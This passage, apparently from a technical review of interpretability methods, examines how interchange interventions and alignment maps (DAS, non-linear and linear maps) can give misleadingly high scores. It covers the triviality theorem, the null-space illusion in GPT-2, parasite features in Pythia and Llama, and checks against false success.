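A small change to the hand-built left-first network from the opening section shows how the proof works. Unit 1 now has the activation x + 1.01y instead of x + y, unit 2 has the activation z, and the network rounds their sum to the nearest whole number. It still adds three digits without error. On the base (1, 2, 3) the activations are 3.02 and 3, and on the source (4, 5, 9) they are 9.05 and 9. The hundredths digit of unit 1 equals y, so the two activations determine all three input digits, but the rounding removes the hundredths and they never affect an answer.

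Swapping unit 1 from the source into the base gives 9.05 + 3 = 12.05, which rounds to 12, as left-first implies. Right-first implies 15. To make the same network match right-first, the proof builds a map as follows:

1. Give each input a label, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3), and let φ turn the activations on that input into two copies of the label. The base becomes (123, 123) and the source becomes (459, 459).
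2. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (459, 123). No input has these coordinates, because the two labels differ, but together they identify both the source and the base.
3. Work out what right-first implies for this pair, which is 1 + 5 + 9 = 15. Pick activations that the network reads as 15 and that no input produces, such as 7.3 and 7.6, and define φ⁻¹(459, 123) to be those activations.
4. Do the same for the other 998,999 pairs of different inputs. Use new activations each time, so that φ stays invertible.

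Right-first now has an IIA of 100% over all million pairs, although the network still combines x with y before it adds z. X-only implies 9 for the same base and source, so a map built for x-only would send (459, 123) to activations such as 4.3 and 4.6, and x-only would also score 100%. The algorithm comes from the map, because the network provides only distinct activations for each input and some way to reach each answer.

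The general proof gives each variable of the algorithm one coordinate and makes every coordinate identify the whole input. It repeats the construction layer by layer, using a spare coordinate in each layer to record what earlier swaps changed. There are always enough unused activations because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five assumptions:

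- Someone could list the inputs one by one, as is possible for all texts or all digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable a coordinate of its own and leave one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The example in the opening section violated the assumption that different inputs have different activations, while the example above satisfies it. When unit 1 carried exactly x + y, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) had the same activations, so no map could give them different labels, and x-only had to fail. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if the activations are exact real numbers. They had no proof for the small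 equality networks, because ReLU units can give different inputs the same activations. They instead tested 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same activations, and nine repetitions with other random seeds gave the same result.

The assumption about outputs can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some words may never be the model's top prediction, whatever its activations. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found this possible in theory but rare in practice.

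The theorem assumes that the network solves the task. It needs this assumption because swapping an input into itself changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer must match the algorithm's. Strictly, the theorem therefore covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, which are the ones that swaps are supposed to tell apart. An untrained network violates the assumption, but the construction has to fail only when an input is swapped into itself, and random test pairs rarely include such a swap.

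The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent could find one from a realistic number of swaps, or that a map fitted to some swaps would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, so experiments are needed to tell how much the theorem matters in practice.

### Hierarchical equality with non-linear maps

Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on networks with 16 neurons per layer. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. When the maps were rotations, IIA for both-relations and left-relation fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. When the maps were ten-layer reversible networks, IIA was close to 100% for both algorithms in every layer.

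The 75% ceiling derived earlier for left-relation in the third layer assumes that the activations after a swap are the sum of a part from the source and a part from the base. A non-linear map can combine the two in other ways, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. An experimenter using rotations would conclude that the network represents the relations early but not at the end, and this difference between layers disappears with non-linear maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in the formal theory, exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where in the network each variable is represented.

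First-object was the exception, which the researchers attributed to the maps' limited capacity. Their evidence is that the non-linear map scored over 99% on its training swaps when it had only 1,000 to fit, but no more than 55% when it had to fit the full 1.28 million.

The network's geometry probably contributes to the difficulty. In the third layer, the two closest inputs with different answers were about 0.09 apart, while the two closest with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart. The layer still encodes information about individual objects, but in tiny differences that a map would have to magnify. In practice, even a flexible map didn't make every algorithm pass.

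### Networks whose algorithm is known

These results leave open whether the non-linear maps found something real that rotations missed. Sutter and colleagues tested this with networks that they had trained to run a known algorithm. The task compares three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r be true if the objects in the first, middle and last pair match. The correct answer is

(p and q) or (q and r)

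which is always the same as "q and (p or r)". Two algorithms follow from the two ways of writing it:

- And-or-and computes M₁ = (p and q) and M₂ = (q and r), and then the output "M₁ or M₂".
- And-or computes q and W = (p or r), and then the output "q and W".

For each algorithm, the researchers trained a network in which fixed groups of neurons in the second layer carry that algorithm's variables. During training they swapped those neurons' values between inputs and adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the algorithm's. They then froze each network and fitted alignment maps for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

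| Network trained to run | Alignment map | IIA for and-or-and | IIA for and-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | Neuron-aligned or linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-or-and | Non-linear | Near 1.00 | Near 1.00 |
| And-or | Neuron-aligned or linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| And-or | Non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tests with neuron-aligned and linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but tests with non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two algorithms. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the hierarchical equality results, because here the correct algorithm is known.

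The non-linear map got nearly all swaps right, so it must have used traces of the separate comparisons that training had not erased from the second layer. For example, suppose only p is true in the base, only q is true in one source, and nothing is true in another. According to and-or, swapping in q from the first source should make the base's answer True, and swapping it in from the second should leave the answer False. But M₁ and M₂ are false in all three inputs. If the second layer held only M₁ and M₂, the two sources would be identical there, and no map could get both swaps right.

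### Random weights

The untrained equality networks mentioned earlier scored above 80% for the both-relations algorithm with the most flexible maps. The test swaps used new random vectors, so the maps had not simply memorized their training examples. Untrained networks for the three-pair task often scored above 80% as well.

The experiments on language models used indirect-object identification and four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. After a swap, the model should use the source's value of this variable with the base's names. If the giver is named first in the source, the answer for this base should therefore become "Kristi".

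Only the two larger models learned the task. But the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes when non-linear maps were fitted to a million swaps in the middle layer. For the two smaller models, the match was worse after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of these models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

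The map's training also suggests that it was learning to do the task. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. However, the researchers found no good alignment for one of five versions of the largest model with different random seeds, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

The researchers also followed the largest model through its training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000.

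| Alignment map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% only as training advances |
| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy, and is near 100% only at the end |

An experimenter who used only the eight-layer map couldn't tell from the IIA whether the model had been trained. Training changed how flexible the map had to be.

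### Does a rock run programs?

Philosophers argued over a similar problem long before interchange interventions existed. An early account of computation held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping turns the system's successive states into the program's. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that such mappings are too easy to find. Suppose a rock passes through three slightly different physical states in three seconds. If we map the first state to the input (1, 2, 3), the second to the partial sum 1 + 2 = 3, and the third to the output 6, then on this account the rock has run left-first. If we instead map the second state to 2 + 3 = 5, it has run right-first.

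David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly under other conditions. If the input had been (4, 5, 9), the rock would have gone through the same three states, so it doesn't add. He also required the system to divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them.

Interchange interventions test Chalmers's requirements experimentally, because each swap tests what the system would have done if one of its variables had taken a different value. A rock would fail, and so would a network that produces the right answers with a different algorithm, provided that the experimenter swaps the values of actual neurons.

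A flexible map removes much of this protection. The map in the digit example has a separate coordinate for right-first's variable, and it gets all million counterfactuals right because someone worked out each answer and wrote it into φ⁻¹. Putnam's mapping is fitted to a single run and this one to every run and every swap, but both assign a computation to states that could equally well be assigned many others. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem in effect a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, since it seems to apply to every causal account of implementation that philosophers had proposed.

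The experiments support triviality less fully than the theorem does. Still, Geiger, Harding and Icard go too far when they write that multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the maps. The networks failed on the first-object algorithm in the equality task, but they reached near-perfect scores for both relation-based algorithms and for the untrained language models.

### Allowing only linear maps

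The simplest response is to forbid non-linear maps. This works completely in the digit example. The network's answer depends on the sum of the two units, and x and y enter unit 1 with almost the same weight, so no linear map can bring in the source's y without its x, and right-first fails. Linear maps also identified the right algorithm in both networks trained on the three-pair task, and in the Pythia model their results roughly tracked whether the model could do the task.

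But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and if they don't, a correct algorithm can fail the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Symbols at different positions can share a direction, so no rotation separates them. The same paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though some variables take up several dimensions, such as the months, which are arranged in a circle. The evidence therefore favors linear maps as a default for language models, but most searches for causal variables have used linear methods, which would tend to miss exceptions.

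Linear maps can be misleading too. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA with a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of a task. In the 2023 control on equality networks, rotations had already done better on untrained networks as the layers got wider. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear maps can make trained language models appear to use features that they don't use.

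### Charging for the map's complexity

An experimenter could allow non-linear maps but penalize them for complexity. Researchers who trained probes faced the same choice a few years earlier, since a complex enough probe can learn a task from almost any activations. Some compared each probe's score with its score on random labels, others plotted accuracy against complexity, and others measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe and the labels. Sutter and colleagues note that these researchers never agreed on a solution, and that there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

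The random-weights control is a rough version of such a penalty, and it is still useful if the experimenter trusts only maps that fail on an untrained copy of the network. For the Pythia model, this rule would exclude the eight-layer map, which scores near 100% with random weights, and would probably allow the rotation. The table above also shows that a simpler map is enough after training, which means training moved the relevant information into a form that is easier to use.

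This check can fail when a network solves the task, because the map no longer has to do the whole task. In the digit network, a much simpler map than the million-entry table gives right-first a perfect score. It reads y from the hundredths of unit 1 and moves the 1.01y term to unit 2, so the new coordinates are x and z + 1.01y. For the source (4, 5, 9), the second coordinate is 14.05. From this and the base's x = 1, the inverse map gives the activations 6.05 and 9. The network has the same activations on the input (1, 5, 9), so it answers 15.

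This map takes one line to describe, and it works only because the network can already add. It would fail on an untrained network, so the untrained-network control wouldn't flag it. The map effectively turns the layer back into a copy of the input, so a swap amounts to changing two of the three digits. The same method is available, at least in principle, whenever a network solves its task and keeps all the information about its inputs.

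A penalty for complex maps would therefore have to be relative to the other candidate algorithms. In this network, left-first needs no map and right-first needs a short non-linear one, so the comparison favors left-first. In a trained network where both candidates need a non-linear map, the ranking could depend on how the experimenter measures complexity.

### Inputs the map has not seen

Another proposal is to require success on inputs that played no part in fitting the map. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but shared names with the sentences used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in the two sets. Even the non-linear map then failed on the untrained model, but it still reached 100% on the trained model, where a rotation also did reasonably well.

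A plausible explanation is that an untrained network responds to each name in a different, arbitrary way, so a map has to learn separately how to make the network predict each one. A trained network has a mechanism that works for names in general, and a map that finds this mechanism also works for names it hasn't seen.

The equality maps were also tested on new random vectors and still scored above 80% on untrained networks. These vectors came from the same range as the training vectors, so a map that had learned to compare vectors across that range could handle them. A harder test would use vectors from outside that range, much as the Alpaca study tested its alignments on new price brackets and new prompts.

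Even a hard test of this kind mainly separates trained networks from untrained ones. It isn't clear whether the test also separates rival algorithms within a trained network, because the researchers tried only one algorithm on the new names. The digit network shows how the test could fail to do this. If an experimenter fitted the one-line map using only digits up to 5, the map would still work for 6 to 9, and right-first would pass.

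### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and give up the idea that implementation should be hard. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some *translation* of the system, meaning the same system with its variables recoded by an invertible function. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations one allows. If one allows them all, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

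They defend this by arguing that if explaining something means knowing how to control it and what would happen if things were different, even the million-entry map succeeds. Someone can use the map to make the digit network answer as though y + z were 14. The interventions are also modular, so changing one variable leaves the others alone. In their view, the feeling that the network doesn't really run right-first comes from a sense of what makes a good explanation, and implementation alone doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

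They argue that a good explanation also has to apply beyond the cases already observed. It should help predict what the system will do with new inputs, how further training will change it, and how it will handle a task whose limits nobody has defined exactly. For example, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by running both-relations, we should expect success with shapes and arrows too, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar versions of a task. For the price task, an unfamiliar version might give the prices in Turkish lira. They expect maps that are foreign to how a system works to be of little use for such predictions.

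By this standard the million-entry map explains very little. It has no entry for the input (12, 5, 9), so it does not predict what a swap with that input would do, while the left-first account and its plain swap of unit 1 apply to it unchanged.

The one-line map is harder to dismiss. It also works for (12, 5, 9), where the left-first and right-first algorithms both predict the correct answer, 26. If a network makes no mistakes, behaviorally equivalent algorithms make the same predictions about its ordinary answers. Predictions can favor one algorithm only if the network makes mistakes, is trained further, or is given a new task that reuses some of the same steps.

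Mistakes are probably the easiest of these to study. For example, Llama's errors on month questions that go past December fit add-then-reduce better than rotation. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on an alignment map, so a flexible map can't produce it.

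## Agreement and addition: swaps that succeed through unused features

Like non-linear maps, swaps along a single linear direction can produce misleading scores. Such a swap can make a network answer as an algorithm implies even if that direction plays no part in the network's ordinary answers.

### A direction made from two unused ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the activations

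h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores unit 1. Unit 2 can affect the output, but its activation is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*. Only unit 3 carries x to the output.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5. The base activations are then (1, 0, 1) and the source activations (5, 0, 5).

| What the swap replaces | Activations after the swap | Output |
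|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

A swap along a direction replaces the base's value along that direction with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The diagonal halfway between units 1 and 2 measures their sum, and the perpendicular direction measures their difference. The swap therefore sets the sum to the source's 5 and keeps the difference at the base's 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

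This works for every base and source, so the hypothesis that the diagonal stores x has an IIA of 100%. Yet replacing both units 1 and 2 in full leaves the output at 1. Unit 1 varies with the input, swapping along the diagonal transfers half of that variation to unit 2, and unit 2's weight of 2 restores it to full size.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object identification task. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information to pick the other name. They had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads.

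Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in that MLP and another in the *residual stream*, the running total of all layers' outputs at a token. They swapped activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. Without a swap, GPT-2 prefers the right name by about 3.5 points on average, making it about 33 times as likely as the other name. The table shows how much of this preference each swap removed and how often it changed the answer. If a swap removes more than 100%, GPT-2 prefers the other name on average.

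| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

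The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the small network. Swapping it removes almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. These directions make up the *null space* of the MLP's output weights. The learned direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, although that part has no effect by itself.

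The test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts, so overfitting to particular names can't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The swap can therefore succeed without the weights that GPT-2 learned for this MLP.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It was also close to the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So DAS can find a variable that the network uses, but its training objective also rewards directions that work through unused features.

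The researchers found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, for example making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping activations along certain directions in the MLPs changed the answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the null-space part of those directions. They also showed that such a swap is roughly equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

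### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that an explanation can legitimately use them. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the two sides overlap.

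Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test of removing the null-space part can reject faithful directions. Inputs generally make a network's activations vary along null-space directions too, so even a faithful direction will usually have a null-space part. Their example is unit 3 of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. With the base 1 and the source 5, Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part from unit 3's direction, swapped along the rest, and got 1.8 instead of 5. They got 1.8 because they used the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the whole line through that vector, which gives the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Unit 3 therefore passes, but so does the diagonal, because this network's output depends on a single direction and a swap along that direction always returns the source's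 answer. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions.

Wu and colleagues add that the small network has more than one valid description. We can split its activations along the diagonal, along the direction at right angles to the diagonal, and along unit 3. These three parts contribute x, −x and x to the output:

x − x + x = x

On this reading, the network copies its input in more than one way, and a swap along the diagonal replaces the first x. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the faithful direction and unit 3 look like part of a canceling pair. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

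The reply also objects that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which by the usual standard means DAS found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had preferred a graded measure because several components often contribute to one answer. The GPT-2 circuits described earlier support their reasoning, because no single attention head in GPT-2 small changed many answers, but three together changed most.

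The two sides agree on the arithmetic but differ on what an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues want to describe everything in the network's geometry that an intervention can reveal, while Makelov and colleagues want to describe how the network produces its ordinary answers. A pair of contributions that cancel on every input adds nothing to the second description, because removing both leaves every ordinary answer the same. Makelov and colleagues also argue that an MLP between any two components that communicate through the residual stream is likely to contain such a direction. They can't rule out a real role for any particular MLP, but it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part.

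### A gender neuron that controls the verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem that doesn't depend on the null space. They start with a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model that knows English will follow both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so swapping the subject's gender should not change the verb.

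Suppose we add one neuron to a layer of the model. Its activation is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model gives the same answers as the original on every input. Suppose the layer also has a direction for grammatical number, and the model writes "is" when the value along it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so let both have the value −0.5.

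| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source, "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Swap the gender neuron | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Swap the number direction | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Swap the diagonal between them | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The diagonal swap makes the verb depend on the subject's gender, although the model never uses the added gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues call that neuron's direction a *discriminative direction*, because it separates the inputs by some property. The number direction is a *steering direction*, because pushing activations along it changes the output in a predictable way. When an alignment map joins two such directions that the network doesn't connect, the result is a *parasite feature*.

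Real models represent many properties of their inputs for many purposes, and any of those properties could supply the discriminative direction without an added neuron.

### Why linear maps make it easier

A one-dimensional swap under a linear map has two parts. It reads the difference between source and base along one direction, r, and writes a multiple of that difference along another, w:

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w

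In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. Other invertible linear maps can make them different, as long as r · w = 1.

Suppose the number direction has the value −2 for singular subjects, instead of −0.5. Swapping the diagonal raises this value only to −1, and the verb stays "is", because a rotation can change the value by only half the difference in gender. A linear map can read the gender neuron and write the result along both axes, multiplying it by a factor λ along the number direction. With λ = 2, the gender difference of 2 changes the number value by 4, from −2 to 2, and the verb becomes "are".

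Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable λ exists when the groups are far enough apart. Suppose the values along the number direction lie between −2.2 and −1.8, and the verb is reliably "is" below −0.5 and "are" above 0.5. A swap between genders must move the value along the number direction by more than 2.2 + 0.5 = 2.7, so λ must be above 1.35. A swap between two sentences of the same gender must not change the verb. If the gender values within a group differ by at most 0.2, such a swap moves the value along the number direction by at most 0.2λ. The sentence closest to the −0.5 threshold is 1.3 below it, so λ must be below 6.5. Any λ between 1.35 and 6.5 works.

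They also proved a version for rotations. A rotation can't amplify the difference, so the groups have to be further apart along the discriminative direction. Rotations are therefore less vulnerable to this problem, but it can still occur.

The proof applies most directly to algorithms that already match the network's ordinary answers, because it shows that swaps within a group leave the answer unchanged. The invented gender rule doesn't match them, since it implies "are" for every sentence about a woman and the model outputs "is". An experimenter who compared the ordinary answers first would reject the rule before running any swaps. The rule is still a useful demonstration because we know that the model doesn't follow it.

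### Gender and number in trained models

To test the idea, the researchers trained alignment maps on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 others for testing. Each map in their new class rotates the layer, then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates only. The swap replaces one coordinate. Applying a linear map to two coordinates adds much less flexibility to an ordinary rotation than applying one to the whole layer would.

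Several verbs can follow each sentence, so the researchers measured how much a swap raised the log-odds of the verb number the rule called for. In Pythia-1B, the rotation-plus-linear maps had strong effects in many layers, with the strongest in layer 4, while rotations had weaker effects. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.83 for the rotation-plus-linear maps and 2.03 for rotations.

In GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as the new maps. The best score was 2.53 for rotations and 2.46 for the new maps, an increase by a factor of about 12 in the odds for both. So restricting the search to rotations, the standard choice in DAS, would not have prevented the false result in this model.

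### Does Llama carry the one?

The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers over 99% of these problems correctly. An algorithm like the one taught in schools adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and uses a third variable to record whether to carry a one. The MIB benchmark had proposed this algorithm for Llama, but the carry variable couldn't be found using rotations.

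Suppose the base is "27 + 64" and the source is "18 + 11". The base's ones digits add up to 11, so it has a carry, and the source has none. If a site stores the carry, replacing its value with the one from the source should lower the base's answer from 91 to 81. A model that adds by another method may have no such site.

A direction that seemed to store the carry was found using the rotation-plus-linear maps, which were trained on 34,400 pairs of prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The best results were in layer 20. Unlike the gender rule, the school algorithm gives the right answer to every problem, so Llama's answers without interventions can't rule it out. A researcher could easily have reported that Llama adds by carrying the one.

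As a control, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for rules that make no sense. Instead of changing the answer by 10 when the carry changes, the swap had to change it by some other number n. For n = 3, swapping out the carry in "27 + 64" should give 88. The maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every n from 1 to 9. Since no plausible method of addition subtracts 3 when a carry disappears, a high score for n = 10 isn't evidence that Llama runs the school algorithm.

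They also removed the two-dimensional part of the layer that the map had used. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes had no measurable effect. If Llama needed this plane to compute the carry, the drop should have been much larger. The test isn't conclusive, because other components could have compensated for the removal, as in the hydra effect.

These results show that the high score was misleading, but they don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. Llama could store one non-linearly, where these maps wouldn't isolate it. But a carry variable may be unnecessary, because Llama's addition on circles, described with the calendar questions, would let it reach the sum without one.

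### How parasites differ from the 2023 illusion

In the 2023 example, the discriminative direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the steering direction affects the output but stays constant on real inputs. Parasite features don't require the first direction to have no effect or the second to stay constant. The discriminative direction can carry information that the model uses for something else, such as gender, which it uses to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs, as the number direction is whenever a subject is plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the 2023 illusion as a special case of the one they describe.

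Wu and colleagues' reply defends directions that overlap with the null space, but a parasite feature can avoid the null space entirely, so the defense doesn't cover it. The objection to a parasite is that only the map connects the two quantities, yet the connection is attributed to the network. It is difficult in practice to decide that two directions are unconnected. Sutter and colleagues give conditions they consider sufficient, such as directions for unrelated properties of the training data, but no complete definition.

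If a site stores a variable and the map can isolate it, swaps of that variable at the site must succeed. A high score is therefore necessary for the claim that the site stores the variable, but it isn't sufficient even when the map is linear, because the same swaps can succeed in a network that doesn't use the variable.

### States that no input produces

In both kinds of false result, the swap may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and its response to that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid when swapping individual coordinates. Suppose all the states for one kind of input lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the source (1, 0) and the second from the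 base (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

Even swapping the right unit can put the network in a state that no input produces. In the small copying network, swapping unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), but units 1 and 3 are equal on every input. The reply by Wu and colleagues describes swaps as staying within the states that inputs produce, which is true when the experimenter swaps the whole layer but often false when they swap only part of it.

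Grant and colleagues measured the effect in three methods, including the Boundless DAS experiment on price ranges. They compared the swapped states with natural ones using the *Earth Mover's Distance*, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. The distance was larger than when they compared natural states with each other. This alone doesn't invalidate any of the methods' findings.

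Some of these departures are harmless. In the hand-built network that adds x and y first, units 1 and 3 both hold x + y. Swapping only unit 1 makes them differ, which never happens on a real input. But the output ignores unit 3, so the swap is still a good test of what unit 1 does. Grant and colleagues point out that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that has no effect on the final answer can still mislead someone who wants to know what an intermediate layer computes.

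Other departures can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. They may produce the answer the hypothesis implies, as the dormant unit does, and may also cause changes the experiment doesn't measure. For example, a swap could produce the right verb in the test sentences but strange answers in other contexts.

Grant and colleagues trained the alignment map with an added penalty for swapped states that are far from natural ones. On the price task, this reduced the distance without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A version that applied the penalty only to the directions carrying the variable also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. The researchers describe this as a first step. The penalty applies to every departure from natural states, including harmless ones.

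### Checks against false success

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places that all the relevant information must pass through, especially the residual stream. A dormant pathway is less likely to produce a false result there, because no earlier component can bypass the swap. But parasites can still occur there, since Sutter and colleagues found both of theirs in the residual stream.

A more general check is to test a site's input side and output side separately. Inputs with different values of the variable should have activations that differ along some direction, and moving along that direction should change the answer. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the plane their maps had found and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary number agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For gender and for the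 carry, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other.

Removing the null-space part of a direction is a narrower version of this check. It can expose the 2023 illusion but not a parasite whose discriminative direction affects later layers. The full check can miss parasites if the two directions overlap, because then the input and output sides appear to match. It is also harder to do when a site has hundreds of dimensions, as in the price task, because nobody can plot the whole space.

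Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorized their training examples, such as the ones that matched untrained language models only for familiar names. It doesn't catch a map that relies on a general distinction the model doesn't normally use for the task, if the model sorts the new inputs into the same groups. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, and raised the odds of the intended answer by a factor of about 37.

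Mismatched algorithms, such as one in which a carry adds 3 instead of 1, test whether the map is flexible enough to fit a rule that the network almost certainly doesn't follow. They are easy to set up because a swap test needs only the expected answer. Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA doesn't take into account the steps the algorithm used to produce that answer. If the mismatched rules score as high as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for the proposed algorithm, although the algorithm may still be right.

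Even if the mismatched rules fail, the proposed algorithm's swaps may still succeed through an unused feature. The network may have a steering direction for the proposed algorithm's outputs but none for the controls' outputs. For example, a model might have a direction that raises a sum by 10 but none that raises it by 3. The controls should therefore use outputs that are about as easy to produce as the proposed algorithm's.

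Experimenters can also compare the size of an edit with natural variation. Muratore and Mathis use linear projections partly so that they can compare an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. If an edit falls far outside that range, the network may be responding to an unfamiliar state. This concern applies to experiments that amplify a signal many times, such as the tenfold amplification in the calendar study and the factors of up to 15 that Grant and colleagues cite.

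A small edit can still be misleading. Sutter and colleagues note that a parasite may move the network into a state that is common, but only for different inputs. In the gender example, a number value of 0.5 might be normal for a plural subject, so measuring the distance to natural states along that direction alone would not reveal a problem. The experimenter would have to check whether the state is normal for a sentence about one woman by comparing it with the states for similar sentences instead of with all natural states.
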